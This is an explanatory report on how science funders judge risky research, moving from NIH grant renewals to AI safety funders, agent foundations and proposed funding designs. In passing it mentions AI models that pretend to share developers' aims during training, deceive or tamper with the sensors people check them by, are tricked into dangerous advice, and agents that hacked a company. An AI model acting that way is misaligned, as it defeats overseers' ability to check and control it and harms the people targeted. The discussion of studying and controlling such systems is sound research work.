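A larger penalty at renewal could also have an innocent explanation. Trying something in an unfamiliar area is valuable partly because a funder can stop if the early results are poor. A good funder might therefore give many newcomers a first grant and renew only a few. The larger penalty would then come from managing risk rather than avoiding it. Applicants may also be more overconfident in new areas, or may have moved into a fashionable subject without the skills it requires.

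The same objection applies to the larger penalties for new investigators. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that reviewers know less about these scientists and should give them more room to explore. But a panel that knows little about someone may reasonably rely more on the results of their first grant.

### Do riskier grants produce more useful research?

Their second test looks at whether inventors used the research. Among grants that NIH renewed, Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often patents cited the papers. The table converts their estimates into percentage differences between the riskiest grants and those in the middle of each measure's range:

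| Measure of risk | Patent citations | After adjusting for the grant's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 46% more | No difference |
| Disruption | 115% more | 55% more |
| Pivoting | 36% more | 66% more |
| Standing out | 16% more, but uncertain | 25% more, but uncertain |

We would expect these differences if risky grants had to be better than safe ones to win renewal. The disruption and pivoting results are the strongest, since they remain large after the adjustment. The result for extreme outcomes is much weaker, because after the adjustment the *least* risky grants on that measure had 64% more patent citations than those in the middle.

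One problem is that the patents cite papers from before the renewal, the same papers Azoulay and Greenblatt used to measure risk. A grant with many papers is more likely to have both a very successful one and a very unsuccessful one, so it tends to look risky on the extreme-outcomes measure. It also has more papers for patents to cite. The number of papers could therefore create a link between risk and patents even if panels treated every grant fairly.

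To judge whether a renewal was worthwhile, we would want to know what the scientist did with the new money, which Azoulay and Greenblatt also checked. Scientists who had pivoted published fewer papers in the next period but received more citations. Those who had stood out published more papers, with no clear difference in citations. Azoulay and Greenblatt find these results less convincing because the analysis amounts to predicting a scientist's later papers from her earlier ones.

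The patent comparison also covers all renewed grants, not just those that barely succeeded. The risky group can therefore have a higher average without facing a higher standard, as the example of the fair panel shows. A few grants also account for much of the patent citation total. The median renewed grant had one citation, while the most cited had 2,887.

Patents are also a narrow measure of success, since a discovery can transform basic biology without leading to an invention. By this measure, NIH's panels appear to have chosen fairly well overall. Renewed grants averaged about 11 patent citations, compared with about 6 for grants that were not renewed, before any adjustments.

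### Could panels be judging novel work too early?

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016; final version 2017) tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 and measured each article's novelty by the new pairs of journals in its references. They found that novel papers took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years after publication. They also describe novel research as having more potential for a major impact but less certainty of having any.

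This could put novel work at a disadvantage when scientists apply for renewal. Suppose a conventional paper gets 40 citations in its first four years and 100 over its lifetime, while a novel one gets 10 in its first four years and 300 over its lifetime. A panel that meets after four years and relies on citations will prefer the conventional paper, even though the novel one will be cited more in the long run. Some papers will not have been published by then. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, about a fifth of the papers that acknowledged an NIH grant appeared more than a year after its funding ended.

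However, the delay shows only that early citation counts can mislead a panel. Reviewers can also read the papers, and the NIH data link novelty to higher renewal rates. The study also leaves out projects that never led to a publication, so it cannot show whether unusual projects are a good investment once the cost of the failures is included.

NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary of the research, goes too far in saying that evaluators are often overly cautious about novel work. Citation patterns cannot establish that, because they don't show what evaluators decided or what else they could have funded.

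### What could NIH test?

In *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, Azoulay (2023) asks NIH to let researchers study its records of rejected applications. They could then see whether the penalty also affects first-time proposals, and distinguish scientists who failed to win a renewal from those who never applied. He also wants experts to check his measures of risk, since nobody has confirmed that scientists would call high-scoring grants risky.

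He proposes four experiments, each with a randomly chosen group:

- **No preliminary data.** NIH would tell some R01 holders early on that their renewal applications should not contain any, so they could plan bolder work.
- **More time.** Some new R01 holders would learn at the start that their grants would last one to five years longer than planned.
- **A different way of voting.** Some panels would use quadratic voting, in which the cost of supporting a proposal rises with the square of the votes. Three votes for one proposal would cost a reviewer as much as single votes for nine. Reviewers could show strong support, but only by giving up influence elsewhere.
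- **No annual reports.** NIH would excuse some R01 holders from yearly progress reports and encourage them to follow their research wherever it led.

Azoulay expects only the longer grants to be expensive. The voting experiment would give results immediately, while the others would take a full grant cycle.

These experiments would mostly show whether different rules lead to riskier research. To find out whether the extra risk is worthwhile, NIH could ask experts to rate the risk of proposals near the funding line, then choose which to fund by lottery. Researchers would have to follow the winners for a decade or more and count the projects that produced nothing. They would probably also need to combine many competitions to see enough rare successes.

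## Do AI safety funders favour research that is easy to evaluate?

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its funders often choose among projects without an agreed way to tell which are succeeding, and some researchers accuse them of favouring work whose progress outsiders can easily see. The largest funder set a higher bar for conceptual work than for most experiments in a 2025 competition. There is little evidence that it did so because conceptual work is hard to evaluate, and there are other good reasons to prefer experiments on existing AI systems.

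### What is preparadigmatic research?

The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of past achievements that researchers accept as a model for further work. They learn from it which problems matter, which methods to use and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools disagree about all of this. One of Kuhn's examples was the study of electricity in the early 18th century, when experimenters held many different views of what electricity was.

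Peer review depends on shared standards. Two crystallographers may disagree about whether a protein will form a crystal, but both can recognise a crystal if one forms. In a preparadigmatic field, which lacks such standards, experts may disagree about whether a finished project achieved anything. Shared standards also have a drawback, because, as Kuhn observed, scientists with a paradigm can neglect important problems that they cannot turn into solvable puzzles.

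### Why is progress in agent foundations hard to see?

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, and its supporters hope to base later safety methods on it. One of its problems is to define what it means for a system to have a goal. Safety researchers worry that an AI system might acquire goals its developers did not intend, and they need such a definition to test for this.

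A natural first attempt is to say that a system has a goal if its behaviour gets the highest possible score on some measure. A chess program seems to qualify, because it plays to win. Unfortunately, so does everything else. For any system, we can define a measure *u* as follows:

*u*(behaviour) = 1 if the behaviour is what the system actually does, and 0 otherwise

A stone in a field gets the highest possible score on its own version of *u*, so by this definition it has the goal of lying there. A researcher could also require the system to reach the same result from many starting points, but a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl does that too. She could require the goal to be much simpler to describe than the behaviour, but then she would have to decide how to measure simplicity.

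After two years she may have five definitions that fail and a better understanding of why. Another specialist might call this real progress, but a grantmaker could easily fail to distinguish it from two years without progress. Someone who tries to stop users from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice can report that the tricks now work 5% of the time instead of 40%. That result is much easier to judge, although it does not show whether the method would work on a far more capable system.

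### How do the main funders decide?

Three charitable funders and one government programme illustrate different ways of choosing:

| Funder | Scale | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Usually one grantmaker, with approval from one other person |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $20 million a round | Recommenders rank applications, and donors divide money among the recommenders |
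| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.65 million in a 2021 report | A small group of managers scores applications and votes |
| Alignment Project | £30 million | The UK AI Security Institute runs the competition |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the funder's technical team assesses incoming proposals and also looks for neglected work to start, partly by interviewing outside experts.

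Open Philanthropy set out its preferences in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a competition for about $40 million. Applicants first sent 300 words, and promising ones then supplied research plans and budgets. For a small grant, those documents and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision.

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where it would have a "high bar". Seven of the eight favourites mainly involved experiments on existing models, such as testing whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims during training. The three with a high bar were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and new designs for more transparent models. An agent foundations proposal would best fit the first or second, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants who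 had a choice to avoid all three.

The call listed theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly as its own area and set no special bar for it. Open Philanthropy wrote that making superhuman systems safe seems to require "a more principled theory" of their behaviour. It acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research.

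The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses several people's judgements without averaging them. Oliver Habryka, who built its selection system, explained it in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), an interview with Chen. Each recommender ranks the applications in the order they would fund them. Donors then decide how much money each recommender should control, and software shows them which grants would result before they commit any money.

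If three recommenders each control $1 million and one ranks a $200,000 theory project first, the project gets funded even if the other two leave it out, much as it would with a golden ticket. But the donors decide last, so they can shift money away from a recommender whose choices seem strange to them.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in enough detail to allow a rough count of theory. Five of them were for formal or conceptual questions about aligning AI:

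- $60,000 to Adam Shimi, whose plans included a formal definition of goal-directedness.
- $35,000 to John Wentworth, to develop ways to test the idea that different minds tend to form the same basic concepts.
- $30,000 to Alexander Turner, to formalise the problem of avoiding side effects.
- $3,273 to David Reber, for theoretical and experimental work on a cautious type of AI agent.
- $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, to write about lessons for alignment from cognition and evolution.

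These five received $130,764, about 8% of all the money and about 20% of the $661,764 for technical AI safety research. That category covers nine grants here and excludes training programmes, forecasting and strategy. The count depends on short descriptions and some debatable choices. For example, including an $80,000 grant for a method of investigating "pre-theoretic fields" would raise the share of all the money to 13%. The figures are also five years old, so they don't show whether the fund's support for theory has since changed.

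The fund's reasons for supporting Shimi show how a sympathetic grantmaker deals with hard-to-judge work. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, doubted that anyone would find a universally accepted definition of goal-directedness, but thought that attempts would expose hidden assumptions. He did not know Shimi's previous field well enough to assess his papers there. He relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, and also considered the standing of the conferences that had published Shimi, his six citations and his weekly meetings with an experienced researcher.

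The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Its funding has since grown to £30 million. The project invited proposals from machine learning and from theoretical fields such as complexity theory and game theory. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution and said one reason was to support conceptual approaches outside the leading AI companies.

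### What is the charge of legibility bias?

Wentworth made the best-known version of the charge in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argues that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter most, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. This is especially hard if the system can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, because evidence of a failure may then disappear. After a few months she understands the difficulty but has no results, and she moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges them. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

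Differences in renewal rates can shift a field toward easy problems even if no funder dislikes hard ones. Suppose 100 researchers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year funders renew 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. After three years, about six people are still working on hard problems and 51 on easy ones.

But the same thing would happen if the hard problems were a waste of money. Wentworth accepts that easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but he assumes that they mostly are not and links to other essays for the argument. He also puts much of the blame elsewhere, including on researchers who shy away from hard problems and on recruitment through student clubs. His essay is the informed opinion of someone who does theoretical work himself, and it contains no data on grants. A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a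 sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system until its legible problems are solved, so solving those problems may bring the release forward and leave less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai mentions funders only once, to suggest that problems obscure to leaders are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders.

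A problem can be easy to understand even when progress on it is hard to judge. Most people can grasp the danger of an AI system with unintended goals, but few could evaluate a new definition of a goal. So even if Dai is right, that does not show that funders reject good proposals because they cannot assess them. One commenter also pointed out that problems that are easy to understand may often be the more important ones, in which case his advice would direct scarce researchers to less important work.

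Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps researchers from other fields apply their ideas to AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), he wrote that he did so partly because he saw a trend among large funders "away from agent foundations and interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models). He gave no figures for this trend. He also said that he did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research himself and preferred to rely on experts.

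Open Philanthropy's call a few months later supports only part of Kidd's claim. None of the call's 21 research areas mentioned agent foundations by name, but seven were under model transparency, which includes interpretability, and one of those seven was a favourite of Open Philanthropy's.

Two grants from 2026 also count against a simple version of the claim that AI safety funders favour research that is easy to evaluate. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the $160 million award to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, its biggest technical AI safety grant yet. Resolution plans both theoretical and experimental work, so only part of the money will pay for theory. Coefficient Giving also took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute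 that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Both grants went to people whose ability is easy to see. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, and Resolution lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain among the former employers of Geoffrey Irving, one of its founders. A funder that cannot judge their ideas might still trust people like this, but turn down an unknown researcher with an equally good theory.

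Smaller donors can sometimes help a less familiar group build that trust. Several of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how AI models learn. Kidd and others make small grants through the platform Manifund, which reports that early public comments from him and another donor probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### What else could explain the preference?

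Funders may have moved away from agent foundations because it produced too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US charity that developed and promoted the field, made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024, after its leaders concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people decided that every similar approach was doomed. The commenter disagrees, because any serious attempt to align AI must still pursue the broad aims of agent foundations. MIRI's decision is also better evidence that the research was too slow than that it addressed the wrong questions.

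The sooner a funder expected a breakthrough, the more confidence it should lose when years pass without one. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that a line of research can succeed. If research that can succeed has a 20% chance of producing a visible result within ten years, ten years without one should lower the funder's confidence to 44%. If the chance is 80%, its confidence should fall to 17%. People who disagree about agent foundations may partly be disagreeing about how soon it should have produced results.

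PIBBSS had moved towards experiments by the time Kidd wrote, and he worried that it was giving up its more unusual research. One of its co-founders replied that she had not been entirely happy with its results after two years. She thought theorists who cannot test their ideas on real systems struggle to tell whether they are making progress, which would mean that researchers need visible results as much as funders do.

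There may also be few strong applicants. Wentworth thinks that progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist, and that most newcomers lack it. If he is right, even a fair funder would make few grants for such work. Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. Researchers would need to see the rejected applications, as they would at NIH, to tell whether funders are biased against good proposals or receive few of them.

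Shorter timelines are a third possibility. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than before, perhaps within a few years. In its 2025 call, it noted that preparadigmatic research often takes years or decades to produce usable methods. If a theory needs ten years and a funder sees only a 30% chance of having that long, the theory must be more than three times as valuable as an experiment that is useful immediately to be the better choice. But Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI develops slowly, and some of its teams hedge across different timelines. AI could also speed up theoretical work, which is one reason Resolution is investing in automated research.

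Finally, work on existing models may be more productive. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuitions rather than sophisticated theory, and predicts the same for alignment. Such work can also be useful immediately. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

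Past success is a weaker guide if future AI systems differ greatly from today's. Open Philanthropy itself expected many current safety techniques to stop working as AI becomes more capable, for example because a system might deceive the people checking its work. That is the main scientific argument for continuing to fund theory, though nobody can yet show how much of the budget it justifies.

### Why do political advocates complain too?

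Some campaigners for AI regulation think that funders are too fond of research of any kind. One, who had led an advocacy group, estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. On the funders' own teams, he counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. He argued that researchers had already produced plenty of good policies that nobody was trying to get enacted. He also argued that funders judged most governance applications without formal criteria.

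These are one campaigner's estimates, and his last point goes too far. Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance call, including the applicant's track record, the project's cost-effectiveness and how the work was supposed to achieve its aim. Still, such a list leaves grantmakers much more freedom than a points system would.

Habryka told Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had stopped advocacy organisations from receiving "speculation grants", which applicants can get before the main round finishes. He said this affected about 25 organisations and guessed that it had delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding.

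Ease of evaluation does not explain this complaint very well. An advocacy group can count its meetings with legislators and the bills it helped to change, whereas a policy paper may have no visible effect. Funders may avoid advocacy because it is politically risky, or because US law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. Familiarity could help explain both complaints, since grantmakers who come mostly from research, and from some kinds of research more than others, may be most comfortable funding work like their own.

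## How should funders support research with no agreed test of progress?

A funder of agent foundations can't simply copy the methods that seem to work in biomedicine, because most of the evidence for them relies on citations or on experts who broadly agree about what good work looks like. The reasoning behind some of these methods still applies, but each depends on something that a small, divided field may lack.

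### Which lessons carry over?

HHMI's judges could choose biologists by their records because biologists largely agree on what counts as a major discovery, but researchers in agent foundations have no such agreement. Manso's argument for tolerating early failure applies only partly here, because it also assumes that scientists expect a reward for late success. If a funder can't recognise late success, job security makes researchers less afraid to fail without giving them a reason to try something difficult.

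Researchers have suggested other signals:

- **How a person's thinking develops.** An experienced researcher would talk to a newcomer from time to time for at least a year, then judge the progress of their ideas instead of a research plan. In one version, established researchers could each choose about five people to fund for two years.
- **Whether they keep asking why a question matters**, and what anyone could do with the answer.
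- **Good criticism**, such as a clear explanation of why a popular idea fails.
- **Success in another field.** In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd praises the organisation for recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science.

The first three signals require a judge who already has good taste, and a school of thought could go on choosing its own students for years without anyone proving it wrong. Success in another field is easier to check, but a brilliant mathematician may still pick a useless question in the new one.

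A large funder can pool the risk of projects that are unlikely to succeed, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists nine lines of theoretical work, including agent foundations. Its staffing estimates for eight of them total 14 to 73 full-time people. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some researchers appear in more than one.

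Suppose a funder backs 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of success. In the last two rows of the table, that 5% comes from a shared assumption with a 25% chance of being right and, if it is right, a 20% chance for each project:

| How the projects are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All independent | 64% |
| Four groups of five, each with its own assumption | 52% |
| All rely on the same assumption | 25% |

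Critics say that much early agent foundations research was based on the assumption that an AI system's way of making decisions is separate from its knowledge of the world. In a large language model, a single network handles both. Defenders reply that they are studying agency in general rather than one design. Either way, a funder with several projects from one school of thought would gain more by adding a project from a different school than by adding another from the same one.

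Wang found that conference papers with a lone supporter did about as well as papers chosen at random, so disagreement among reviewers is not a reliable sign of hidden quality. In a field with rival schools, disagreement may also reflect the reviewers' views more than the proposal's quality. A reviewer who thinks agent foundations makes no sense will give every such proposal the worst score. This does little harm in a competition for agent foundations alone, but it could exclude the whole field from a general AI safety competition that averages scores.

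A funder could ask two reviewers from each school of thought to score a proposal. If reviewers from the same school agree but the schools disagree, the dispute is probably about the approach, and the funder might let the school that supports the proposal decide. If reviewers from the same school disagree, the proposal may be weak or the scores may be noisy.

### Is the work hard to evaluate because it is confused?

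If agent foundations is hard to evaluate because its ideas are confused, a patient funder would only fund more confused research. Critics have some reason to worry about this, because Alex Altair, who works in the field, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his research. The powerful agents that concern him do not exist yet, and he thinks current AI models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough facts about agents and need to understand them better. He compares this to Alan Turing's 1936 work on computation, where he doubts that experiments solved any of the problems.

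One objection, made in a reply to Altair, is that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusual in being so neatly defined. Researchers can already test a theory of agents on humans and, cheaply, on existing AI models. If the theory doesn't help explain either, why should anyone trust it about future systems?

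Another commenter answered that Einstein's thought experiments and information theory also began with reasoning, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that such theories succeeded only because scientists later checked them against experiments.

The historical examples show that a theory can deserve support before anyone can test it, even though a correct proof can still describe nothing real. A funder can reasonably wait several years for a test, as long as the theorist can describe what one might look like.

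### What could count as progress in the meantime?

Researchers have proposed several signs that a funder could look for before a theory leads to a working safety method:

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A dissolved confusion | A proof that two desirable properties cannot coexist | Nobody needed both properties |
| A theorem that others use | Another group builds on it | Both groups belong to the same school |
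| A definition precise enough to test | Researchers use it to design a test for deception | The definition misses the real danger |
| A prediction about a real system | A theory predicts how a model will behave | Future systems work differently |

The field's own aims include impossibility results, according to a summary quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026). The example of deception comes from Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He wants a definition of "deceptive alignment" precise enough for researchers to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing.

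Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, emphasises predictions about real systems. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she describes "Idea Readiness Levels", adapted from a scale that engineers use for new technologies. She would like PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7, where the evidence for them is enough to persuade other people. Her example is Adam Shai's work, which applies computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, to AI models. However, his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to help.

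Adam Scholl objected in the same discussion that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon would probably not have described their work as depending on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, suspected that Carnot and Shannon had learned a lot from the industrial technology of their time. They disagree mostly about how soon to expect feedback from the real world. A funder could ask each applicant what sign of progress they expect and when, and let them revise the answer if they explain why.

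### How do the possible designs compare?

| Design | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several years' support for individuals | Someone who can recognise a promising theorist | One school funds its friends, or people drift |
| Small first grants, then renewal | Signs of progress that appear early | Researchers choose questions with quick answers |
| Several funders deciding independently | Funders with different advisers and tastes | They all consult the same few experts |
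| A draw above a threshold | A minimum standard that rival schools accept, and enough proposals | The threshold excludes unfamiliar ideas |
| Prizes for results | A judge who can recognise success afterwards | Researchers can't afford to work unpaid |

Small first grants are the easiest to start with, but they may be too short to reveal much. Most of Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants in AI safety lasted less than a year. One researcher who had benefited from early-career funding thought relatively little had come of such grants, but offered no statistics. Another replied that the grants had not been a fair test, and wanted commitments of at least two years with few required outputs. Kidd says the ideal training for people who connect theory with experiments lasts 12–24 months, compared with ten weeks for MATS's main programme.

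An unusual project is more likely to be funded when several funders decide independently. If each of three funders has a 30% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one will is 66%. But if each also has a 10% chance of backing a hopeless project, the hopeless project's chance of funding rises to 27%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes separate tracks with different recommenders, who estimated how much good extra money would do for each applicant. Separate tracks help preserve different tastes within one organisation.

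Prizes avoid having to predict who will succeed, but someone has to pay for the work first. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes one solution in *The Survival and Flourishing Fund*. Investors buy "impact certificates" in a project, and a charity buys the certificates from them if it likes the results. In the blog's example, certificates that cost $50,000 sell for $75,000. That price would not attract investors to a theory with a 10% chance of success, because they would need $500,000 to break even on average.

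### An illustration with $5 million a year

Suppose a fund combines several of these designs. All the numbers here are invented. Once the fund has been running for six years, its annual budget might look like this:

| Use | Number | Terms | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grants | 10 new each year, 20 running | Two years at $100,000 a year | $2.0 million |
| Renewals | 4 new each year, 16 running | Four years at $150,000 a year | $2.4 million |
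| Outside checks | – | Pay for people to test or use the results | $0.4 million |
| Administration | – | – | $0.2 million |

These grants are not unusually large. The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each.

The fund appoints six assessors from different schools, the same number as the judges in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Each assessor independently chooses one first grant. The fund draws the other four first grants from proposals that at least two assessors from different schools consider coherent and relevant to AI safety.

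After 18 months, each researcher writes down what they have learned, including which ideas failed and why. The fund then renews up to four grants. A grant qualifies if someone outside the researcher's school of thought can point to a specific advance and explain its use. If more than four qualify, the fund draws lots among them. If fewer qualify, it keeps the remaining money so nobody has to pretend a weak project has succeeded.

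Whether the renewal step helps depends on how well the assessors can judge progress. Suppose one in five first grants supports a line of research that would eventually matter if it lasted six years. The table shows how many such lines the fund would support for the full six years from each year's intake, keeping the $4.4 million spent on grants fixed and letting the number of grants vary:

| Renewal decision | Chance of renewal for promising work | Chance for other work | Promising lines supported |
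|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 40% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Somewhat informative | 60% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Very informative | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| No review: everyone gets six years | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |

If the assessors can't recognise progress at all, the fund would do better to choose fewer people and support them for six years without review. A somewhat informative review is only slightly better than none, and that advantage could disappear if the prospect of review pushes researchers towards easier questions. This is a good reason to pay for outside checks before making renewals more competitive.

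The fund would also support 36 people at once, which might be half the number now working in the field or more than the total. To find ten good newcomers every year, it would probably have to recruit from mathematics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, and it should expect to make fewer grants in some years.

### Is there enough time for theory?

A six-year grant that starts now would end in 2032. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen warns that both work for companies that sell AI, but a funder who believes them has a good reason to prefer work that helps within two years. A theorist may partly agree. *My research agenda in agent foundations* takes the view that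 one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI development, though its author continues with theory because it is what they do best.

AI could also make unfinished theory more useful. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could continue research that humans would need decades to complete. Even partial progress may help, because people can direct those systems better when they already understand the subject. A critic responds that such work is still perhaps ten times less useful if advanced AI arrives soon, and that it takes time away from more urgent safety work.

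The two views lead to quite different decisions. The earlier example assumed that an unfinished theory is worthless, so a ten-year theory with a 30% chance of being finished in time had to be more than three times as valuable as an immediately useful experiment. If AI can recover 40% of the theory's value when it is left unfinished, the theory would need to be only 1.7 times as valuable as the experiment, or 2.7 times if AI can recover just 10%.

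Africa expects AI to take over well-specified technical work first. In March 2026 he thought AI was unlikely, within 18 months, to replace human judgement about which definitions capture the real problem, and he advised grantmakers to stop funding routine execution and fund open-ended and conceptual work instead. He admits that the evidence on this kind of judgement is thin. He also suggested that AI might automate theory 6–12 months later than experiments. The best models solved about half of the problems in the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and scored similarly on a test of open-ended software engineering, so he judged well-specified theory to be roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. Any lag may be short, since the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier had just risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. But those problems were already precisely stated,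 and much of the work in agent foundations is working out what the problem is.

Theorists reported a similar divide in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. One who works with David Lorell said that AI models were good at finding known results and writing code, and could sometimes complete routine proofs, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. Lorell was still testing two newer models, Fable and Sol, and had so far found that they mainly improved on what earlier models already did fairly well.

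Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests first automating the kinds of alignment research that are easier to check, then using that automated research to help automate conceptual research safely. If that works, human theorists could hand over much of their work. But a commenter on the essay points out that people can evaluate alignment only with their own judgement, which may be faulty. A funder that can't tell whether one human theorist has made progress would have the same trouble with a thousand AI-written theories, and less time to decide.

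This makes people who can judge theories more valuable, at least until AI can do that reliably. The illustrative fund could prepare by paying some researchers to write clear definitions, record failed approaches and check AI-generated proofs for relevance as well as correctness. Expiring grants would free about $1.6 million of its annual grant money each year, so it could redirect most of its budget within three years if AI began to produce good theory.
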